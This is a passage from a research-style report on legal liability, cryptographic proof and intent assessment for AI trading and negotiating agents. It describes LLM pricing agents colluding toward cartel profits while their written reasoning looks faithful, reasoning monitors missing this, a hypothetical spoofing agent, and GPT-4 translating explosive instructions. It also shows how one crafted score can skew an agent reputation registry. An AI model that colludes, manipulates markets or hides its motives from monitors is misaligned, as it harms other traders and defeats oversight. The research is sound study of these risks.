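For payments from a consumer's bank account, including those by debit card, the main rule is Regulation E. A customer who promptly reports a stolen card loses at most $50. But if the customer gives someone else, such as a relative or co-worker, access to the account and that person exceeds the authority given, the official commentary makes the customer fully liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If this applies to agents, the customer bears the whole $900. It may not apply directly, because the regulation refers to a "person", which means a human or an organisation. A bank could argue that the agent's provider is that person, or that the customer made the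 payment using software.

Credit card law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's conduct gave others good reason to think the user had permission. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company had let a pilot use its fuel card for certain flights, and the pilot charged about $89,000 to the card for other flights. A federal appeals court held the company owed the money, because the fuel sellers could reasonably believe the pilot had authority.

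A shop that receives an order from a customer's agent, with the customer's card, could make the same argument. Signed mandates might weaken it, since a shop that has seen a $300 limit can't reasonably believe the agent may spend $900. But selective disclosure normally hides the limit from the shop and shows it to the payment side, so a customer would probably have a better case against a payment company that received the limit and approved the $900 anyway.

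Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted, usually governs bank transfers by businesses. The business generally bears the loss from an unauthorised transfer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. An exception applies if neither the business's own people nor anyone who got access through its systems caused the transfer, but this rarely helps when the business's own agent did. The bank must also have obeyed any written agreement or instruction that restricts which orders it accepts. A business that puts a $10,000 daily limit only in its agent's prompt will therefore probably bear the loss from a $40,000 transfer, whereas the bank would probably bear it if it had accepted the same limit in writing.

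Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, consumers can reclaim some payments that they did authorise, including many card payments, a right with no close equivalent in the American rules. It applies only if the authorisation did not state the exact amount and the charge was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. The customer must ask within eight weeks. Someone who let an agent spend up to $1,000 on a racket, when similar ones cost $200, might recover a payment of $900. The bank could reply that the customer had signed a limit of $1,000, or that the agent's closed mandate did state the exact amount. Laurence Booth, chief executive of the British payments company Trust Payments, told ABC Money that the UK's rules largely assume that a person makes and authorises the purchase.

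These rules would probably not settle a dispute about the cooperative's tokens. If its agent had sold 60 units instead of 40, the exchange would point to the valid signature and its own terms of service. The cooperative would have to claim against the operator under its contract with the operator.

The law is also unsettled on when a customer can recover a loss from the company that provided the agent. Under American common law, an agent who exceeds their authority can owe the principal compensation. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of that law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. On this view, the customer has misused a product or the product has failed, and whether they can recover the loss depends on the contract, consumer law and whether the provider was careless. Providers often write the contract in their own favour, as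 Robinhood does by holding customers responsible for every trade. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, but the customer still has to show that the provider is liable.

The signed mandate may matter most in this kind of dispute. If the customer's own key signed a limit of $300, the provider can't easily claim the customer agreed to $900. If the provider signed on the customer's behalf, as AP2 allows, the customer may say the screen showed $300 while the provider says it showed $900. The signature can't settle this, because the provider could have signed either amount.

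## What can negotiating agents prove to each other?

When the cooperative's agent sold 40 units, it may have told the buyer that it held them and had authority to sell them. The buyer can check both claims. The agent signs a fresh random number with its account's key to prove that it controls the account, and the blockchain shows that the account holds 40 units. A signed mandate (see the previous section) shows that the cooperative authorised that key to sell. But the units could leave the account a minute later, so the buyer should insist that the agent put them into escrow before the buyer pays.

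Agents that bargain over terms may want to prove harder things, such as how much they can pay or how they will behave. In a second example deal, a research firm's agent offers the cooperative a private market report. The report is worth $100 to the cooperative, and the firm could earn $40 from it in other ways. The agents agree on a price of $70.

### Signed transcripts and the last signature

The agents sign every message and include the hash of the previous message in each one. Afterwards, either side can show that these messages were signed with the two keys and exchanged in this order, and that one side accepted the other's offer. Neither can alter a message or remove one from the middle. The transcript doesn't show that its statements were true, or that the two sides didn't also talk somewhere else.

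The end of the transcript is less secure. Suppose message 7 is the firm's offer to sell for $70, and message 8 withdraws it. The cooperative's agent could discard message 8 and sign an acceptance that directly follows message 7. Both sides would then hold valid transcripts, but only the cooperative's would end in a sale. Outside timestamps can show when each message existed, but not when the other side received it.

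Whoever signs last also has an advantage. If the firm signs a contract at $70 and sends it over, the cooperative's agent can delay its own signature while it looks for a cheaper report, or show the firm's signature to a rival and ask for a price of $65.

When two agents sign a contract by exchanging messages, they face the fair-exchange problem of ensuring that either both sides get what they were promised or neither does. They can't solve it by exchanging more messages. At the start, neither agent holds a contract with both signatures, and at the end both do. Each message reaches only one agent, so at some point one must hold a complete contract while the other doesn't, and the one with the complete contract can then stop responding.

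The usual solution is a third party, such as a program on a blockchain, that makes the contract binding only when it has both signatures. In some designs, the third party gets involved only if one side stops replying. Whoever signs second can still wait until the deadline, so the deadline should be short, perhaps a few seconds for two agents.

Swapping money for a digital file works similarly. The firm sends the report in encrypted form, and the cooperative pays $70 into a blockchain contract that releases the money only if the firm publishes the decryption key. But the cooperative can't read the report until it has paid, and may then find it worthless.

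An independent evaluator could read the report first, but would then control the payment. Sun and colleagues found this weakness in ACP and ERC-8183, two designs for paying agents. If the evaluator refuses to approve good work, neither design gives the seller an established way to get paid within a set time.

### Proving a spending limit

Before bargaining, the cooperative's agent might want to prove that it can't pay more than $80. If the firm believes this, it has no reason to hold out for $90. The agent could pay from a wallet contract with a public limit of $80. If the real limit is $78 and the cooperative wants to keep that secret, the wallet can enforce a hidden limit instead. The cooperative would publish a commitment to the hidden limit and give the firm a zero-knowledge proof that this limit is at most $80.

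An agent can show that it will follow a rule, such as never offering one customer a better price than another, by running in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and letting the other side read its attested source code.

These proofs cover only one wallet or program, so the cooperative could have $95 in another wallet. It can easily prove that it has at least $80 by showing the money. To prove that it has no more, it would need a complete list of its accounts, which raises the same difficulty as proving that an operator has no hidden accounts.

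### Programs that read each other

An agent may also want to make a conditional promise: "I will cooperate if you will." Suppose two agents swap market data, and each must send its file before seeing the other's. Each can send good data or junk. The table shows what an agent's principal gains:

| | Other agent sends good data | Other agent sends junk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends good data | $30 | $0 |
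| Agent sends junk | $40 | $10 |

An agent earns $10 more by sending junk, whatever the other agent does. If both send junk, each gets $10 when it could have had $30. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that the players can escape it if they submit programs that can read each other. Both submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, send good data. Otherwise, send junk.*

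The two texts match, so both players get $30. If one player submits anything else, the other's program sends junk, and the player who switched gets at most $10. Neither can gain by switching alone, which makes the pair of programs a "program equilibrium". *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to a 1984 paper by McAfee, written before the term existed.

Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least its "threat point". A player's threat point is the most it could get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the data swap, the threat point is $10.

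Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space makes two programs different. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a more flexible program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none, so nobody can exploit it. Earlier work had shown that two copies of DupocBot do find the proof if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

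A program can also simulate its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one simulation cooperates outright and all the others copy it. An opponent that always sends junk can exploit this program 5% of the time, but it would average $11.50, compared with $30 from cooperating.

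All these programs have full information about their opponent. Duclaux and colleagues also modelled programs that get only partial information, such as which family of models the opponent belongs to. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. Cooperation can harm outsiders, since two sellers could use the same method to keep prices high. A shop's promise to match its competitors' prices is also a conditional commitment, and *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that such promises can support a monopoly price.

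With AI agents, each side could compare the attested hashes of the other's program, model and prompt with its own. Current methods cannot prove how a large language model will choose. Simulation requires only a runnable copy of the other agent, but few firms would share one unless it stayed inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

### Showing a secret without giving it away

The research firm still has a problem with its report. The cooperative won't pay without seeing it, but once it has seen it, it has no need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in the 1960s. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that the two agents negotiate inside a TEE:

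1. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the secret.
2. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the secret to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the TEE releases the secret to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
4. If either refuses, the TEE deletes everything.

In their model, the secret is worth ω to the buyer, and the seller can earn a fraction α of that without a deal. If the seller reveals the secret with no protection, the buyer takes it and pays nothing. The seller therefore reveals nothing and earns αω, and the buyer gets nothing. Inside the TEE, the two agents can safely split the gain from a deal, which is (1 − α)ω. If they split it equally, the price is:

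P = αω + ½(1 − α)ω = ½(1 + α)ω

For the market report, ω is $100 and α is 0.4, so the price is $40 + $30 = $70. The firm and the cooperative each gain $30 compared with making no deal. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, if the TEE is secure and the agents faithfully pursue their principals' interests, then in the only equilibrium the seller reveals everything and the buyer pays this price.

A buyer might try to get a better price by giving its agent a small budget. With $50, the cooperative's agent couldn't pay $70, and the firm might accept $50 because that is still more than the $40 it could earn elsewhere. But the cooperative couldn't buy any report whose seller could earn more than $50 elsewhere. The firm could also respond by revealing only the part of the report worth about $71. The usual formula would then give a price of $50, and the cooperative would gain about $21 instead of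 $30.

A zero-knowledge proof could establish facts about the report without revealing it, but the buyer has to know which facts to ask for. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and gets proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds using little fuel, but the product is an elephant. Agents in a TEE can examine the whole product.

The result depends on the TEE's security. The researchers suggest splitting each valuable secret among TEEs from several providers, so that no single provider could steal it. The secret is safe only if the providers would expect to lose more in penalties than they could gain by colluding. If it is too valuable for the penalties to deter them, the seller should reveal only part of it. The model also allows for agents that misjudge the price, and the buyer's budget limits how much it can lose if its agent overpays.

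The agents also have to recognise when it is safe to talk. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten models as sellers of an invention, in 2,000 runs. They told the model whether it was in a TEE and sometimes let it call a tool that reported whether an attestation had passed. Another model scored how much the seller revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything):

| What the seller's agent was told | Average score |
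|---|---|
| It was not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It was in a TEE | 0.45 |
| It was in a TEE, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It was in a TEE, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim of security made the models reveal about 50% more information, and proof added little on average. The effect of proof varied widely between models. Seven revealed more after a successful check, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed about 71% less. All ten revealed less after a failed check.

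None of the agents ran in a TEE, and the attestation results were invented. But even in a real TEE, a model's only information about its surroundings is the text it receives, which a dishonest operator could write. The firm would be safer if ordinary code checked the attestation and withheld the report from the agent until the check passed.

### What the principal can still do

A proof about an agent applies only to that agent, and its principal can still act in other ways. In program equilibrium, a program's output is the player's final move. But if the principal can send junk data after its program has chosen to send good data, the other side gains nothing by reading the program.

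The cooperative could also send more than one agent. In the NDAI design, the report is deleted if a negotiation fails, but the cooperative still learns that the agents didn't reach a deal. It could send agents with budgets of $50, $60 and $70 to work out roughly what price the firm would accept. To stop this, the firm would need to know that all three agents worked for the same buyer.

Side deals are even harder to detect. The firm's agent may run a program that provably charges every customer $70, while the firm privately refunds $20 to one favoured customer. The proof would still be valid, because the program did charge everyone the same price.

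Finally, a principal can refuse to do what its agent agreed to. If the cooperative's agent promises payment on delivery, the cooperative could empty the wallet before the report arrives. Putting the money in escrow before the negotiation prevents this. But escrow can't enforce a promise not to share the report, which the TEE releases to the cooperative once the deal is complete. The firm then has to rely on a deposit, a court, or the cooperative's concern for its reputation.

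### Agent cards and reputation

In Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, an agent lists its skills and how to reach it in a file called an agent card. A signature on the card shows which key was used to sign it, but not whether the description is true. The same goes for credentials that agents issue to themselves, such as "I am model version X", which *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes as part of an agent's identity.

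*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should link the operator, the service's address, the model or software version, the wallet's authority, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. A card can list all of these, but most need separate proof.

ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description, which can include its card. The reputation registry stores reviews, and the validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. An early version of *ERC-8004* states that it can't guarantee "that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". An owner can also sell an agent's identity, and the reviews stay attached to it.

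Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry, and little of value in the other two:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
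| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. This isn't conclusive, because unrelated people can share a source of funds. But the reviews also come from suspiciously few accounts. By 1 September, Shen and colleagues had counted 505,567 submissions from 21,872 addresses, and a single address had written every review on the Gnosis blockchain.

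The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the contract accepts almost any number as a score. To move an average from m to a target t when there are already n reviews, an attacker can submit one review with the score:

(n + 1)t − nm

Suppose the research firm's agent has 10 reviews averaging 95. A rival could cut the average to 20 with a single score of −730, for less than a cent on Base. If the contract allowed only scores from 0 to 100, the rival would need 38 scores of zero, which would cost about ten cents.

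The early version of the standard limited scores to that range and required agents to authorise their reviewers. Requiring authorisation would have kept out strangers, but it also let an agent choose who could review it. The contract that Xiong and colleagues studied has neither rule. It stops only an agent's owner and authorised operators from reviewing the agent, and they can get around this by using a new account.

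Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a payment or task, using a median, and limiting the influence of reviewers funded by the same source. These changes would help, but the firm could still buy its own report through an account that appears unrelated, get its $70 back, and post a review with genuine proof of payment.

### When a software deal binds its user

If the cooperative regrets buying the report, it probably can't get out of the deal in the US by arguing that no person agreed to it. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), under which programs can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because a program helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract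 would bind.

Xu writes that agents cannot enter contracts. This is true in the sense that the agent doesn't become a party, but the contract can still bind the cooperative and the firm.

The firm still has to show that the acceptance was the cooperative's act. UETA lets the firm show this in any way, including by showing how well a security procedure works. A signature from the agent's key would be good evidence, especially if an attestation ties the key to the approved program. If the operator exceeded its authority, the ordinary law of agency helps decide who bears the loss.

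UETA also lets individuals cancel some mistaken orders. Someone who orders 100 reports instead of 10 from an automated seller can cancel if the seller's program gave them no chance to correct the error. They must promptly notify the seller, return what they received, and not have benefited from it. This rule covers errors by a person dealing with a program, so if the cooperative's own agent made the mistake, the cooperative would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually makes cancelling harder.

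Under a similar rule in Singapore's Electronic Transactions Act 2010, a contract between programs is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the programs' actions or the resulting contract. A party can still object on other grounds, such as that the terms were too vague or that one side knew the other had made a mistake. A program doesn't know things in the way a person does, so in the *Quoine* case Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counted, which a later section covers.

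## Does a proof of the computation show why the agent acted?

Suppose the operator passes every check so far. The log is complete, the approved program and model produced the 400-unit order, nobody steered them, and the order was within the mandate. The regulator still wants to know whether the agent placed the order to mislead other traders. That depends on the agent's intent, meaning the aim for which it acted, so answering the question requires a definition of intent that works for software.

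The definitions below don't require an agent to be conscious. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023) point out in *'Put the Car on the Stand'* that a court can't replay a person's thoughts. It instead decides whether the facts are consistent with the person having acted on purpose, and an investigator can do the same for a program.

### Three definitions of the agent's intent

Two quite different agents could have placed the cooperative's orders. Suppose the recorded inputs include a news report that arrived after the buy order and made the token look less attractive.

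An investing agent orders 400 more units because it expects to make $100 on them. It doesn't plan to sell, so it would gain nothing from a brief rise in the price. When the report arrives, it changes its assessment, cancels the order and sells 40 units.

A spoofing agent wants to sell 40 units at a higher price. It expects its buy order to raise the price from $100 to $101, which would bring in an extra $40. The order costs it $5 on average, because somebody might fill it before the agent cancels. The agent would have cancelled the order with or without the report.

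Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. Under Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action could cause the result.
4. It aims for the result, or it had an alternative that, by its own estimate, was less likely to cause the result.

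The spoofing agent and the investing agent both meet all four conditions for the rise in price. If the investing agent estimates that the price has a 60% chance of rising after its order and a 10% chance otherwise, doing nothing was an alternative less likely to cause the rise. Ashton defends this broad clause with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head and denies meaning any harm. The clause works less well in a market, where large orders often move prices, because almost every large buyer would count as intending to raise the price.

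Ashton also defines oblique intent, which covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain if its plan succeeds. The standard example is a plane's owner who plants a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The owner obliquely intends the passengers' deaths even if the bomb is unreliable, because they will almost certainly die if it explodes. Similarly, if the spoofing agent's plan works, the trader who buys the 40 units will pay $40 too much.

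Another definition, ulterior intent, covers a commitment to do something later if a certain situation arises. It is relevant to spoofing because a spoofer plans the cancellation when placing the order. But an investing agent that always cancels on bad news is also committed to cancelling, so the regulator has to find out which situations would make the agent cancel.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a narrower definition based on cause and effect. Roughly, an agent intended to affect a result if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that result. If the agent chose action a over an alternative a′, it intended to affect the result O when:

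U(a) ≤ U(a′, with O fixed as it would be under a)

U is the agent's expected gain. O must also be the smallest set of results that satisfies this condition, which leaves out most side effects. The two agents expect these gains:

| | Places the order | Places no order | Places no order, but the price rises anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing agent | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Spoofing agent | $35 | $0 | $40 |

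If the price were going to rise anyway, the spoofing agent would do better without the order, since $40 is more than $35. It therefore intended to affect the price. The investing agent would still place the order, so for that agent the rise was a side effect.

The result depends on which alternative the investigator compares the action with. Suppose the exchange pays $10 to any account that posts an order for 400 units. If the investigator compares the spoofing agent's 400-unit order with placing no order, the agent acted for both the higher price and the $10. If the alternative is an order for 300 units that would have raised the price just as much at the same cost, the agent acted only for the $10, because that is the only reason to prefer 400 units. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with a natural default, such as doing nothing, but accept that people may disagree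 about the right comparison.

Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on how the investigator divides the world into variables. If the price and the other trader's loss are separate variables, the spoofing agent did not intend the loss, because it would have placed the order even if the trader had lost nothing. If a single variable represents the money that changed hands, the trader's loss is the same thing as the agent's gain, so the agent intended it. In the companion paper *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton shows that two such causal definitions don't count the deaths on the plane as intended, and extends both to cover oblique intent.

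*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the central comparison but corrects a fault in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner move from intending to affect a variable to intending to bring about a particular outcome. Under their definition, the agent intends to bring about only the best outcome it considers possible. Suppose an outside investor occasionally pushes the price up by $5, whatever the agent does. The spoofing agent would count as intending the $5 rise, which it can't influence, and not the $1 rise it set out to cause. The corrected definition requires the agent to believe that its action can cause the outcome, so only the $1 rise counts as intended.

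The three definitions therefore disagree about whether the agent intended some of these results:

| Result | Ashton | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 rise after the spoofing agent's order | Yes | Yes, if $1 was the best possible rise | Yes |
| $1 rise after the investing agent's order | Yes | No | No |
| The other trader's loss, as a separate variable | Yes, obliquely | No | No |
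| $5 rise that the spoofing agent could not influence | No | Yes | No |

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which an investigator can use without knowing what the agent wants. The investigator guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as checking whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. If so, the agent intended the outcome.

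The behavioural version agrees with the original if the agent always picks the best action, however its situation changes, and changes its action only when it gains by doing so. A language model fits that description only roughly. The behavioural version is also so broad that a thermostat counts as intending to warm the room, because it stops heating when something else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues consider the definition more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

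### Why the trace doesn't settle the question

The argument against reading the agent's intent from a proof of the computation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The proof shows what the model returned for the inputs that occurred.
2. Under the causal definitions, the agent's intent also depends on what it would have done with inputs that did not occur, such as news that the price was about to rise anyway.
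3. Two agents can respond identically to every input that occurred and differently to others.
4. Therefore, the recorded inputs and outputs don't settle what the agent intended, even with a perfect proof.

The first premise restates what a proof of inference covers, and the second follows from the definitions. Ashton's broad clause relies on the agent's own estimates of what each action would cause, which may also be missing from the trace. Ashton expects investigators to find such estimates more easily in an algorithm than in a person, because they can look inside the algorithm, but notes that some algorithms never explicitly predict the results of their actions.

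Experiments with the video game CoinRun support the third premise. The aim of the game is to collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. On a normal level, an agent that seeks the coin and one that merely runs to the end make much the same moves, so a recording could not show whether an agent was seeking the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on normal levels, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent intended to get the coin.

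Judson and colleagues give an example involving a collision. A self-driving car sees another car signalling a right turn, enters the intersection and hits it when it goes straight on. The car may have been careful, reckless or looking for a chance to cause a crash. The careful car and the crash-seeking car could even give the same explanation, that moving forward would probably not cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal. Two questions about other situations distinguish all three:

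| | Could a different signal have made it wait? | If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Careful car | Yes | No |
| Reckless car | No | No |
| Crash-seeking car | No | Yes, to lure the other car into its path |

For the cooperative's trade, the regulator could ask whether the agent would have placed the buy order if the price had been about to rise anyway, and whether it would have kept the order open if the news report had never arrived. The investing agent would have done both, and the spoofing agent would have done neither.

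An investigator can get some evidence from the sequence of events. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, calculate how close an agent's behaviour comes to the best way of causing a result. If p is the chance that its behaviour leads to the result, and p_max and p_min are the chances under the best and worst alternatives for causing it, then:

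intention quotient = (p − p_min) ÷ (p_max − p_min)

Suppose that just before the buy order these chances are 64%, 70% and 10%. The quotient is 54 ÷ 60, or 0.9. The gap of 60 percentage points is the "scope of agency", which measures how much influence the agent had. Suppose that just before the cancellation the quotient is 0.3 and the gap is 20 points. The method weights each quotient by its gap:

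(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

If the investigator counts a score of 0.8 or more as evidence of intent and 0.2 or less as evidence against it, this result is inconclusive. The method then generates similar scenarios and adds their scores until it reaches a conclusion or a preset limit.

The argument above also applies to this method, because calculating p requires knowing what the agent would have done in every situation that could have followed. It also requires a model of how the market responds, which is probably harder to build than the traffic simulation in which Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method. And a high score wouldn't rule out that the agent was investing, because a large buy order is a good way to raise the price whatever the reason for placing it.

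### The model's weights fix its other answers too

A defender of proofs could object that a proof of inference also fixes the model's weights, and that the weights determine how the model would respond to any input. If so, the proof already settles what the agent would have done in other situations.

This is correct in principle. An investigator with access to the committed model can change one sentence in the input, run the model again and prove that it produced the new answer. No court can rerun a human trader's decision with one fact changed. At 6.4 cents a proof, the cost given earlier for Sable, a thousand such tests would cost $64.

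But someone still has to choose which versions of the input to ask about. If an input contains ten details that could each be present or absent, there are 1,024 versions of it. With 30 details there are over a billion, and proving the model's output for all of them would cost about $69 million. The weights also determine only the model's part of the agent's behaviour, so to find out what the whole agent would have done, the investigator has to restore its program and memory and simulate the exchange's replies.

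For smaller programs, a tool called soid, from Judson and colleagues, can prove what a program would do in a whole family of cases, such as every position of another car between two points. It translates the program's code into logic and uses an automated solver to produce the proof. A human investigator still writes the questions and decides when the answers are sufficient. Judson and colleagues tested soid on a simulated car and a small medical decision program, both far simpler than a large language model.

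The answers can also be hard to interpret. Ward and colleagues tested their behavioural definition of intention on GPT-4, a model from 2023. In one test, they told it to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when they edited the conversation so that the user had already said "banana", but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. This is consistent with GPT-4 intending to make the user say "banana".

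In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped translating once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or it may have known from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm once the explosive was named.

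The same problem could arise with the cooperative's agent. Suppose the investigator adds "the price will reach $101 whatever you do" to the input, and the agent no longer places the buy order. It may have dropped the order because the order was no longer needed to push the price up, or because the unusual sentence led the model to reason about the rules on manipulation or treat the situation as a possible test. The next section covers tests that try to separate these explanations.

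### Written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A proof of inference can show that the model produced this text and that the operator didn't add it later, but it doesn't show that the reasoning led to the action. The model might write "the token is cheap, so I should buy 400 units" and still place the same order if someone deleted that sentence or replaced it with its opposite.

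Researchers call reasoning faithful if it gives the factors that actually produced the action, but models' reasoning often fails to do this. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who inserted hints into questions and found that reasoning models mentioned using them less than 20% of the time. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so even a complete record of the written reasoning may omit steps that affected the action.

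Lee and Park asked whether faithful reasoning goes together with good behaviour. They had nine language models set prices in a simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, two or three firms, all run by the same model, chose their prices at the same time. Before each choice, the model read its own previous price, its rivals' previous prices and its profit so far, then reasoned step by step. Lee and Park told it to maximise long-run profit, and in one of two versions of the prompt they added that a lower price might attract customers.

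To measure collusion, Lee and Park compared the firms' profits with two benchmarks. With three firms, ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.37 and a profit of 0.123 per firm in each round. A cartel would charge 2.00 and earn 0.248. The collusion score is:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means competitive profits, 1 means cartel profits, and a negative score means the firms earned less than they would under competition. An average profit of 0.186 would score about 0.5.

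Lee and Park then compared the causes stated in the models' reasoning with the causes visible in the models' behaviour. In the two-firm market, a separate language model read the reasoning and listed every causal claim, such as "my competitor's price affects my profit". Lee and Park kept the claims that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds. To find the actual causes, they mainly used a statistical test of whether one quantity's past values help to predict another. If a rival's earlier prices improve the forecast of a firm's next price, the test records a link between them. The match score measures how closely the stated links agree with the actual ones, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

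With three firms, Lee and Park used a simpler comparison. They recorded which rivals the reasoning mentioned and tested which firms' prices helped predict other firms' prices.

Another measure, the intent gap, compares each model's declared attitude with its prices. Lee and Park used keywords to classify the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classified a price as competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above and neutral if it was close. A gap of 0 means that each category was as common in the reasoning as in the prices.

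| Model | Collusion, two firms | Collusion, three firms | Match score, two firms | Intent gap, two firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
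| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 had the highest match score and still earned profits above the competitive level in both markets. A monitor that looked only for mismatches between reasoning and behaviour would have found little wrong with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most collusive model. It described the causes of its prices less accurately, but it was fairly open about its attitude, since its reasoning was about as cooperative as its prices. Lee and Park found no significant relation between collusion and faithfulness across the nine models, but nine is too few to rule one out.

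Lee and Park accept that someone who read the Claude models' reasoning, such as a regulator, could have identified the coordination. They didn't test how often a human or automated monitor would spot collusion by reading it. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's subtitle, that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion.

The two-firm collusion scores are probably too high. Lee and Park describe 1 as the maximum, but Sonnet averaged 1.04 with the profit prompt. They put the competitive profit at 0.183 and the cartel profit at 0.316, but the standard demand formula gives about 0.223 and 0.337 with their market settings. Those figures would lower Sonnet's score from 0.98 to about 0.79 and GPT-5's from 0.56 to about 0.30, and would put Mistral slightly below the competitive level. The three-firm scores would hardly change, so the main finding still holds.

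The faithfulness measures are also crude. Three firms have only six possible links between them, and a model that regularly mentions both rivals is credited with all six, whatever it writes about them. Some of the scores don't fit their definition. In one GPT-5 run all six links matched, which should give a score of 1, but the paper reports 0.68. In the two-firm market, GPT-5 lost its lead to Qwen-2.5 14B when Lee and Park counted only claims that appeared in at least 20% of rounds. The intent gap has a different weakness, which is that it counts two firms that both hold the cartel price as neutral, because neither charges more than the other.

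The market was also much simpler than a real one, with identical firms and no changes in cost or demand. The results may not carry over to newer models or to an agent that trades tokens. But the point doesn't depend on the exact scores. If the cooperative's agent had written "a large buy order will raise the price before I sell", that sentence could be a faithful account of spoofing.

### Evidence from inside the model

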